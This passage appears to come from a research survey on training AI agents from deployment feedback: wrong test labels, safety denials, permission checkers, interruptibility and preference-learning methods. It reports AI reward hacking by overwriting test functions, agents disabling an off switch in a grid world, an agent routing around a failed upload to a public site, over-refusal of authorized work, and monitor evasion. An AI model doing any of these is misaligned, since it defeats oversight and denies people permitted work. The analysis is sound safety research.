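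Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from a dataset that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model. The dataset's makers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. On cases that the bug report described, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the real fix. Language models reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of all the patches wrong. One of the wrong patches stopped a login service from checking that the connection was encrypted. No person reviewed the verdicts. With a second model's review included, the share is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough.

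Other estimates are much higher. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests from the task description, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and runs them on attempts that had already passed. Rajan reports that it refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks. It refuted 43.5% on one of these, DeepSWE, where Rajan confirmed errors in only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches. The studies used different models and attempts, but much of the gap may come from what they count as an error. About 40% of Rajan's DeepSWE patches behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but he counted a patch as wrong only if three model reviews agreed. He calls his 0.9% figure a lower bound.

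Developers can ask a language model to write the missing tests, but Rajan found that 61.9% of such repair tests were defective and rejected the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behavior. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches these defects. This check is possible in a benchmark but rarely in live use.

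### Tests that reject correct work

People also write tests that are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one bug in the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

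The audit seems to contradict the survey's finding that human-written tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, because the evidence comes from different samples. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, where false rejects are concentrated. Rajan and *TestJack* examined attempts that had passed, where the only possible error is a false accept. Neither approach shows the overall balance between the two errors. The flawed tasks the audit found make up about 16% of the full benchmark, but OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited.

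OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others checked too little. The engineers chose too little checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents that reviewed the same tasks.

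Experts built these benchmarks, and thousands of people have used them. A company's own test suite has usually had less scrutiny, although its programmers know better what the code should do. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train agents on such checks and measure the effect of their errors. The evidence on training comes mostly from mathematics, and a later section covers it.

### One result for dozens of steps

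Even a correct label may apply to steps that don't deserve it. Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 steps to handle the lamp. At step 3 it opens the wrong one of the customer's two orders, and the other 19 steps are what a careful employee would have done with that order. The attempt fails, and simple reinforcement learning makes all 20 steps less likely. Working out which steps deserve blame or praise is called *credit assignment*.

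Trying the same task many times helps separate the mistake from the careful steps. The careful steps appear in successes and failures alike, so the updates that reinforce them and those that discourage them roughly cancel. Training still discourages opening the wrong order, because that appears mostly in failures. A deployed agent usually gets one attempt at each task, so this averaging has to happen across different customers and takes far more data.

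Another approach is to work backwards from the user's complaint to find the step that went wrong. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort earlier steps into those that introduced the error, passed it on, or only revealed it. The model then proposes small repairs and judges which would have resolved the complaint. On two public datasets, SIRCA located root causes more accurately than the best earlier method, by 36.59% and 13.51% in relative terms. However, it never reruns the agent to test whether the proposed repair would have worked. If the complaint is mistaken, it will also look for the cause of an error that doesn't exist.

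*SABER* (2025) separates actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, from actions that only read, such as looking up an order. Deviations in the read-only actions had little or no effect on success. A developer with little time could therefore check the state-changing actions first, although a wrong lookup can still cause a wrong refund.

In programming, a judge can score each step by itself. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a program and revise it after a failed test, and it scores every version on hidden tests, not only the last. This works because a bad program does little lasting harm and the model can often fix it on the next turn, whereas a refund to the wrong person is harder to reverse.

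### Failures the agent did not cause

Suppose the payment provider is down for an hour and 200 refunds fail. A judge that scores attempts by tool errors labels all 200 bad. The agent may then learn to avoid the payment tool or to send customers to staff, when it should have waited and tried again.

Benchmarks have this problem even under controlled conditions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. The audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair. In 43% of those, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package, a public web service or a web page. The maintainers removed these dependencies or fixed them to one version, which a shop can't do with its payment provider. Some attempts could also fail because the agent or the checking program ran out of memory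 or disk space.

Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to detect interruptions and stop the test. For learning, the equivalent is to leave the affected attempts unlabelled. Identifying them requires a record from outside the conversation, such as the provider's status log, because an error message often doesn't show who was at fault. For example, an agent can cause a "service unavailable" error by sending requests too quickly. Leaving out every failed call would also create a loophole, and Jackson and colleagues' coding agent learned to make broken tool calls because of such a loophole. Some behavior during an outage still deserves a label, since telling the customer her refund has failed for now is better than telling her it is on the way.

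### When the test results are wrong

A wrong tool result can also ruin work that was correct. Chen and colleagues tested this on 184 programming problems by swapping the expected outputs of two tests, so that no correct program could pass either. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, which could be a correct test or one of the swapped ones, and it could revise its program up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the programs worked.

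All six models got worse as the turns went on. They included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and small open models with and without COBALT training. Most had their largest drop at the first revision, when they changed a program to satisfy a false test, and did not recover. GPT-5 fluctuated, often undoing a bad change once it saw a correct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining, although it improved steadily on the same kind of problem when all the tests were correct.

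The models seldom cheated openly by writing the expected answer into the program. For most of them, between 40% and 70% of the errors were what the researchers call semantic drifting, in which the model revised its reading of the problem and solved a different one. The resulting program looks like an honest attempt, so a reviewer might not notice that the problem had changed.

Ordinary training made the small models more prone to these errors, raising the count in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. The researchers then added examples with false test results to the training data, while still scoring each program on the hidden tests. The count fell to 85, and the share of problems solved after eight revisions rose from 41.4% to 50.5%. The model had learned to keep a correct program when a test contradicted it. It also did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, which the researchers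 attribute to greater caution about feedback in general.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some outcomes take weeks to appear. Programmers may *revert* a change (remove it from the code), or a customer may reopen a support ticket. Such events can expose errors that no test covered, because by then people have used the result.

Suppose an agent makes 100 code changes that pass all the tests, and nine of them contain a serious bug (all numbers invented). Within a month the programmers revert five of the nine. They also revert three good changes because the company's plans have changed. The other four bugs are in a feature that hardly anyone uses. If the judge accepts everything that passes the tests, its precision is 91%. If it waits a month and accepts only the changes still in place, 88 of the 92 it accepts are good. Its precision rises to about 96%, but it wrongly rejects the three good changes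 that were reverted.

A reopened ticket is harder to interpret. The customer may be back because the refund never came, or because she has a question about another order. A ticket may also stay closed because the customer asked her bank to reverse the charge instead. The Terminal-Bench repairs show that a correct solution can later stop working when a package or web service changes. The more time passes, the more of these other causes can affect the result. A short note on why someone reverted the change or reopened the ticket would remove much of the doubt, if employees take the time to write it.

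Delay also means that evidence may arrive after the agent that produced it has been replaced. A coding agent that gets new weights every five hours, as Jackson and colleagues describe, could go through 67 versions in two weeks, and the later versions may no longer make the same mistake. Late outcomes are therefore of limited use as labels for such an agent, but they can still show how far to trust the faster outcomes. In the example, the company learns from the reverts that at least five of every 100 changes that pass its tests are bad, which it could not have learned from the tests.

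## What a safety denial teaches

A safety denial stops an action before it can have any result, whereas a tool result arrives after the action has run. The denial may come from a person who clicks "no", a permission rule, a filter that inspects each action, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach). These denials can look much the same in a log, but the agent should learn different lessons from them depending on why the action was denied. The examples below are invented.

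| Reason for the denial | Example | What the agent should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action was harmful | The agent tries to refund an order that the customer never returned | Not to do it again |
| The rule is too broad | A filter blocks every email with the word "password", including one that explains how to reset it | Nothing, because the developers should fix the rule |
| The user wanted something else | An employee declines a correct refund because the customer has just asked for store credit | What this customer wants |
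| Context was missing | The filter can't see that a manager approved the $900 refund for the sofa | To attach the approval to the request |
| The sandbox lacked a permission | The agent can't save a receipt because the folder is read-only | To ask for access |

A denial may also come from a checker that gave no verdict. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which are language models that approve or block an agent's actions in the user's place. The researchers sent Claude Code's recorded checks to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to perform the second, more careful stage of the check all 197 times. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so blocks on 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

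### How often a denial is right

Suppose the shop's agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 3% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The filter decides correctly about 97% of the time, but only 18 of its 47 denials, or 38%, are right. Safe actions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the denials.

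Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real filter. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At these rates, about 81% of the filter's denials would be right if 20 in every 1,000 actions were harmful, but only 29% would be right if 2 in every 1,000 were.

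A filter's error rates can be far worse when nobody has stated what the agent may do. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. On such tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized ones. If approval counts as the label "good", the Youden index was 0.09 for Claude Code, −0.03 for Codex and −0.11 for Qwen Code. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which the checkers blocked authorized and out-of-scope actions, so a denial here gave almost no information about whether the action was authorized.

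Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. This time they approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the authorized ones. When the agents got the statement, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 complete runs. The statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a company's own rules may not be. Even so, a developer who sees many such denials will probably gain more by writing down the missing rule than by training on the denials.

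### The outcome that never happens

A customer or an accountant may notice the damage from the two harmful actions that the shop's filter allowed. The 29 safe actions it blocked never ran, so no later event can show that blocking them was a mistake. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which a decision determines which cases ever get an outcome.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there were no records to check for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

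In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y given features X among cases that the decision D allowed to have an outcome. It doesn't estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability across all cases with those features. If the shop's filter blocks every refund above $500, its records contain no outcomes for those refunds. A judge that scores denials as failures labels the missing outcomes "bad". The agent may then stop proposing large refunds, after which the log records no new denials of them either.

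Replaying old cases doesn't solve this. Suppose a looser filter would have allowed 30 of the 47 blocked actions. Based on the shop's records, anywhere from none to all of those 30 could have been harmful. D'Amour shows that uncertainty about a new decision system grows with the share of cases that the old system denied and the new one would approve.

A randomized trial can recover some of the missing information. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when two decision processes are both in live use. Suppose the shop sends refund requests at random to a strict reviewer and a lenient one, in equal numbers, so that each gets about the same number of customers who are owed a refund. If the lenient reviewer approves refunds for 50 more of these customers, she must have wrongly denied about 50 fewer. The shop can therefore compare the two reviewers' wrong denials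 without observing the outcome of any denied refund, although it can't tell which denials were wrong.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation, since one reviewer may allow a case that another would have blocked, and its outcome can then be observed. This works for refunds, where a mistake costs the shop a known sum, but no company would let through some of its agent's database deletions at random to learn their outcomes.

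### What an approval is worth

Approval lets an action run, but it may be weak evidence that the action is safe. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because nearly all the commands could be safe, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

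These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a habitual approval is. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a command is safe is 98.0% before review and 98.2% after approval. The Youden index is about 0.11, and it falls to 0.02 with the catch rate seen after 50 prompts.

The calculation combines real users' approvals with the testers' catch rate. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing the prompts with its own filter, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is much better than Yang and colleagues found for Claude Code's checker, but Anthropic used commands whose danger was plain from the text, while most of the errors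 Yang and colleagues found depended on unstated rules.

People pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so an approved plan is probably better evidence than an approved command. A rejected plan is still a poor label for safety, because the user may just prefer another approach.

Some commands count as approved even though nobody decided to approve them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a training system counts every command in these sessions as approved, a single click could produce thousands of "good" labels for commands that nobody read.

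### Penalizing, dropping or just obeying

Training can penalize the agent for a denial or drop the attempt from the data. A denial can also stop the action at run time without being used in training.

*Steering RL Training* compares penalizing answers with dropping them, which it calls screening. The experiment trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass without solving the problem, by overwriting the function that tested its answer. With no intervention, the trained model did this on 79% of test problems. In the other runs, a monitor flagged cheating answers during training, and a flag either cancelled the answer's reward for passing the test (the penalty) or removed the answer from the update (screening).

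With a monitor that was always right, both methods worked. The model cheated about 0% of the time after training with penalties and 0.9% after screening, and it solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts so that it was right only 90% or 70% of the time. They also tried two realistic monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a language model acting as a judge.

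Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening. Across all the monitors, cheating ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But penalties from an inaccurate monitor did more harm to the model's programming ability. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. When the monitor flags an honest solution, the model is penalized for good code.

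A monitor's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would prevent cheating. The language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Using the judge to penalize the model still gave some protection, although the model learned less programming. When the judge was used for screening, two of the three runs ended in cheating.

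The one penalty run that failed used the monitor that was right 90% of the time. It failed because cheating still scored higher on average than an honest wrong answer. A correct answer scored 3 points, plus 0.5 for the right format, and a flagged answer kept only the 0.5. A cheating answer therefore scored 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 the tenth time, an average of 0.8, while an honest wrong answer scored 0.5. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake would have lost the extra point too.

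Screening failed in a different way. When the monitor flagged a large share of the answers, few were left in each update, and a larger proportion of those were cheating answers it had missed.

Each setup had only three runs, and most ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal, so the comparison between methods is rough. The artificially weakened monitors also made random errors, whereas a real filter tends to repeat the same ones. If most of the shop's 29 wrong denials involve expensive furniture, penalties will teach the agent to avoid refunds for expensive furniture. Screening would leave those refunds out of training, so the agent would learn nothing about them. Penalizing what a monitor detects can also teach an agent to hide the behavior rather than stop it.

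Claude Code shows how a denial can work purely as a rule at run time. The agent receives the denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. Anthropic points out that a wrong denial then usually sets the agent back by one retry. The protection also works even if the agent has learned nothing. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The filter blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Without training or a stored note, the agent might try the same thing again later.

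A denial stays in the conversation, so it may affect what the agent does next even if the model's weights are fixed. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that seven models avoided harmful actions 9 to 52 percentage points more often after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a session. If earlier routine work can change an agent's caution that much, earlier denials may change it too.

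### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some learning algorithms respond to being stopped and others don't. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only meant to keep it out of the rain.

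The paper compares two classic algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning updates the value like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

and Sarsa like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action taken next, even if an overseer forces it on the agent.

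Suppose the shop's agent has two steps. It can pass a refund to staff, which earns 0.6 and ends the task, or prepare the refund itself, which earns nothing yet. If it prepares the refund, it can then pay, which earns 1. An overseer can force it to stop instead, which earns 0. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and suppose both learners already know what paying and stopping are worth. Without interruptions, both value preparing the refund at 0.9. Then the overseer interrupts once, and the value of preparing becomes:

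- Q-learning: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.90
- Sarsa: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.81

If the overseer interrupts half of all refunds, the Sarsa agent's value for issuing a refund settles around 0.45. This is less than the 0.6 for sending the refund to staff, so the agent learns to send them every refund. The Q-learning agent's value for issuing a refund stays at 0.9.

Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer forced.

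The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the overseer can't interrupt with certainty from the beginning. A filter that always blocks refunds above $500 breaks this condition, for the same reason it creates selective labels. Orseau and Armstrong warn that dropping the interrupted attempts to solve this is also likely to introduce a bias.

The result also depends on which action the log records. In the example, Q-learning was unaffected because the log recorded the forced action, "stop". If it had instead recorded that the agent chose "pay" and earned 0, the value of paying would have fallen to 0.5 and the value of preparing to 0.45, even for Q-learning. An agent like Claude Code receives denials as tool results, so a training system that used its transcripts without marking the denials would make this mistake.

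*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. It showed that an agent's response to interruptions depends on its algorithm's objective. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take interruptions into account. Earlier researchers had suspected that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does, but a version of Sarsa can still ignore interruptions.

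In a simple grid world, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and a direct search method disabled it. In a second grid, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it, which shows that an algorithm that ignores an overseer's interference can also ignore real damage to itself.

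These proofs cover problems small enough for the agent to store a value for every state and action. Reinforcement learning for language models usually adjusts the model directly towards higher reward, which is closer to the direct search methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The results of Langlois and Everitt suggest that a language model trained on total reward would learn to avoid denials unless the developers kept them out of the reward.

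### Over-refusal

An agent that draws too broad a lesson from denials will hold back from actions it should take, which researchers call *over-refusal*. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) cites an earlier study, *The Autonomy Tax*, in which agents trained to resist malicious instructions also began to refuse legitimate tool operations.

One benchmark has 106 workplace scenarios based on public incidents. A model is given a request, a proposed action and the evidence, and decides whether to proceed or hold. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models wrongly held authorized work in 28.1% of cases and wrongly allowed unsafe work in 1.0%. In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices to welfare recipients using a method that a legal review has called unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the matching scenario, there is a single notice, with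 signed confirmation that it is lawful and fits the facts, and that the recipient got a fair process, but 24 of the 30 still held it.

The exact rate depends on who decides the right answers. When the majority vote of three independent raters replaced the benchmark owners' labels, wrong holds rose to 41.1% and wrong approvals fell to 0.36%. The imbalance remained in every version Serdar and Mertayak tried.

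Differences between the tests may explain why Yang and colleagues' checkers instead let most out-of-scope actions through. Serdar and Mertayak gave their models all the evidence needed for the decision, often in cases that resembled famous disasters, while Yang and colleagues used routine clean-up jobs with a missing rule. Models seem to react to how dangerous an action looks, so they can be too strict when a case resembles a disaster and too lax when it looks routine.

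Chatbots have a similar problem, though older tests no longer show much of it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models consistently refused at most 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older test, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in a newer one, FalseReject. In the same paper's results for OR-Bench-Hard, another test of over-refusal, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The filter therefore caused almost three quarters of the apparent refusals, and training the model to refuse less might leave most of them in place.

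*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). A drop in harmful actions after training on denials could therefore mean only that the agent has become more cautious overall. *AgentBoundary* (2026) can help test for this, because its sets of tasks keep the tools and workflow the same and change only the facts that make an action allowed or forbidden. For the shop, one task might include the manager's approval for the $900 refund and another might leave it out. An agent that has learned the right lesson pays the refund if it has the approval and asks first if it doesn't.

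## How feedback becomes a change in weights or memory

How much damage a wrong label does depends on the learning method. Suppose the agent tells the customer with the lamp that her refund is $40, and she replies, "I paid $60, not $40." Some methods use only the fact that she objected. Others use her words to work out which part of the message to change, or store her correction as a rule for later. All of them have to make some assumption about whether she is right, because the order record showing what she paid may not be in the training data.

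### Copying accepted attempts

The simplest method is to discard the attempts that the judge rejected and fine-tune the model to reproduce the ones it accepted. This training raises the probability of every token in an accepted attempt. In the earlier table of 100 refunds, the 12 false accepts would go into the training data, while the seven false rejects would only deprive the shop of some good examples.

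This method assumes that everything in an accepted attempt deserves copying, including a needless lookup or a clumsy closing line. It also assumes that accepted attempts are better than the model's own, which may be false if an older model produced them. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on answers from WildChat without selecting for approval. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. After fine-tuning, the model's score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its answers with a reference model's, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests whether it follows checkable instructions. Keeping only approved answers would have removed some of the bad ones, but users may have approved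 GPT-3.5 answers that were worse than what the newer model would have written.

### Pairs and single ratings

Rejected attempts contain information too, and training can use it by pushing the model away from them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

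loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

Here r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to answer y for request x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before this training. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in r affect the loss. The loss depends only on how far r for the better answer exceeds r for the worse one. It shrinks as that difference grows, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

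As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, DPO takes a formula for the probability that a person prefers one answer to another and rewrites it using the language model's own probabilities. The usual formula assumes that people sometimes pick the worse answer, but less often when the difference in quality is large. It doesn't account for customers who all misremember a price in the same way.

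Live use seldom supplies pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Users' edits do, as in the coactive learning of Tucker and colleagues, but otherwise a person or model has to produce the second answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had a model rewrite each logged answer in light of the user's next message, and treated the rewrite as the better answer. If the user was mistaken, such a pair ranks the worse answer higher. DPO training on pairs from real conversations slightly lowered the scores of the open model Qwen3-8B, from 82.6 to 82.0 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 43.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

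*KTO* (2024) describes a method that needs only a good or bad label on each answer, which suits thumbs-up buttons. In the paper's experiments, it matched or beat methods that use pairs of answers. For an answer labelled good, the loss falls as r rises above a baseline, z₀, which reflects how far training has moved the model overall. For an answer labelled bad, the loss falls as r drops below that baseline. *SLIME* (2026) points out that KTO can handle very uneven numbers of good and bad answers because it gives each group its own weight. A shop with 900 thanks and 100 complaints could count every complaint nine times, including any false ones.

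The two formulas also differ in how much a label that contradicts most of the others changes the weights. In DPO, an example has more effect the further earlier training has moved the model against it. When the quantity inside σ is −4, the effect is almost double what it was at 0. In KTO, the effect shrinks instead, and for an answer labelled good it falls to about a fourteenth of its starting size when β(r − z₀) is −4. An isolated wrong label therefore disturbs KTO less, but a correct label that comes after many wrong ones also has little effect.

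### Rereading the answer in hindsight

When a refund message states the wrong amount, training on a thumbs-down makes the model less likely to repeat the greeting as well as the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the customer's reply to identify which words need to change.

Their method has three steps:

1. The agent answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The training software gives the same model the request again, this time with the user's reply and an instruction to use it as a guide. The model does not write a new answer. The software only reads off the probability that the model now gives to each token of the old one.
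3. For each token, the software compares this probability with the original one.

The comparison is the log-ratio

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where y_i is the token, y_<i the part of the answer before it, x the request and o the user's reply. Training makes tokens with a positive value likelier and tokens with a negative value less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email and then wants it in a more formal tone, which gives words such as "Hey" and "Quick" strongly negative values. When the user instead asks an unrelated question ("What is 27×4?"), the values stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

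In the lamp example, the important token is "40". The table uses invented probabilities for three versions of the conversation. In each version, the customer writes "I paid $60, not $40".

| Situation | Probability of "40" before her reply | After her reply | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She did pay $60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| She paid $40 and has forgotten her discount code | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
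| She paid $40, and the model can read the order record | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.17 |

The first two rows are identical because the model has the same text in both cases. Training lowers the probability of "40" just as much when the customer is wrong. In the third row, the record limits the damage only if the model gives it more weight than the customer's confident claim. A model that tends to give in to users will strengthen that tendency by training on its own reactions.

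The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the method, which assumes that users tend to send the replies that bring them the most reward and that the model takes a reply into account exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The average log-ratio of a whole answer is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the user's reward and Z is a normalization term. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method implicitly maximizes the user's reward. But Z also depends on the answer, so maximizing the log-ratio is not quite the same as maximizing the reward. The reward is also the user's own, so a customer who wants $60 that the shop doesn't owe her gives a high reward to the wrong refund.

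The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. When they trained it on a random sample of WildChat instead, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the model did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions. Li and colleagues ran the method on another selection from WildChat, and Qwen3-8B fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval. They were comparing it with their own competing method, and they trained only a small add-on to the weights, so this was not an exact replication. The gains seem to depend heavily on the data and the setup.

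### A vote and a hint

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model improved over long deployments with real people by turning each of their follow-ups into only a single reward. OpenClaw-RL, from Wang and colleagues, uses a judge that votes +1, −1 or 0, and adds a hint to this kind of reward.

The judge first checks whether the next message or tool result contains a real correction. "Thanks, looks good" and a passing test contain none, so they produce only a vote. If there is a correction, such as an error message that points to a particular line, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without it, much as in the hindsight method. The loss is the sum of a term for the vote and a term for the hint.

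The system limits how far a single hint can move the model in two ways. It caps the size of each log-ratio, at 1 in the experiments with personal assistants, so the −2.64 for "40" would become −1. If there are several possible hints, it also picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. Both make training more stable, but neither tests whether the hint is true. The vote doesn't check the hint either, because the judge derives both from the same message. If the customer has forgotten her discount code, the vote and the hint will both be wrong.

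Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted how many sessions it took the agent to meet a user's preferences unprompted three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users, with two commercial-style memory systems for comparison.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
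| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slow because few messages contained one. Training the weights worked better than memory only when the users shared a model. The preferences, such as a minimum length or a warm phrase, were also easy to detect from the surface of the text. The student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, and the agent learned to provide it in about 12 sessions. The method has no step for checking whether the agent should satisfy a preference.

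### Sorting feedback before learning from it

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and label each one. A point is a "Fix" if an answer must address it to fully satisfy the original request, and a "Spec" if it is an optional refinement. Points that are unclear, contradict the request or ask for something new are "Null". In the paper's example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

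Fixes and specs each train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Null points are not used for training. The adapter for fixes changes the model's default behavior through the hindsight method, with a second term in the loss that keeps the model close to its old behavior. The adapter for specs reads the request and the draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change.

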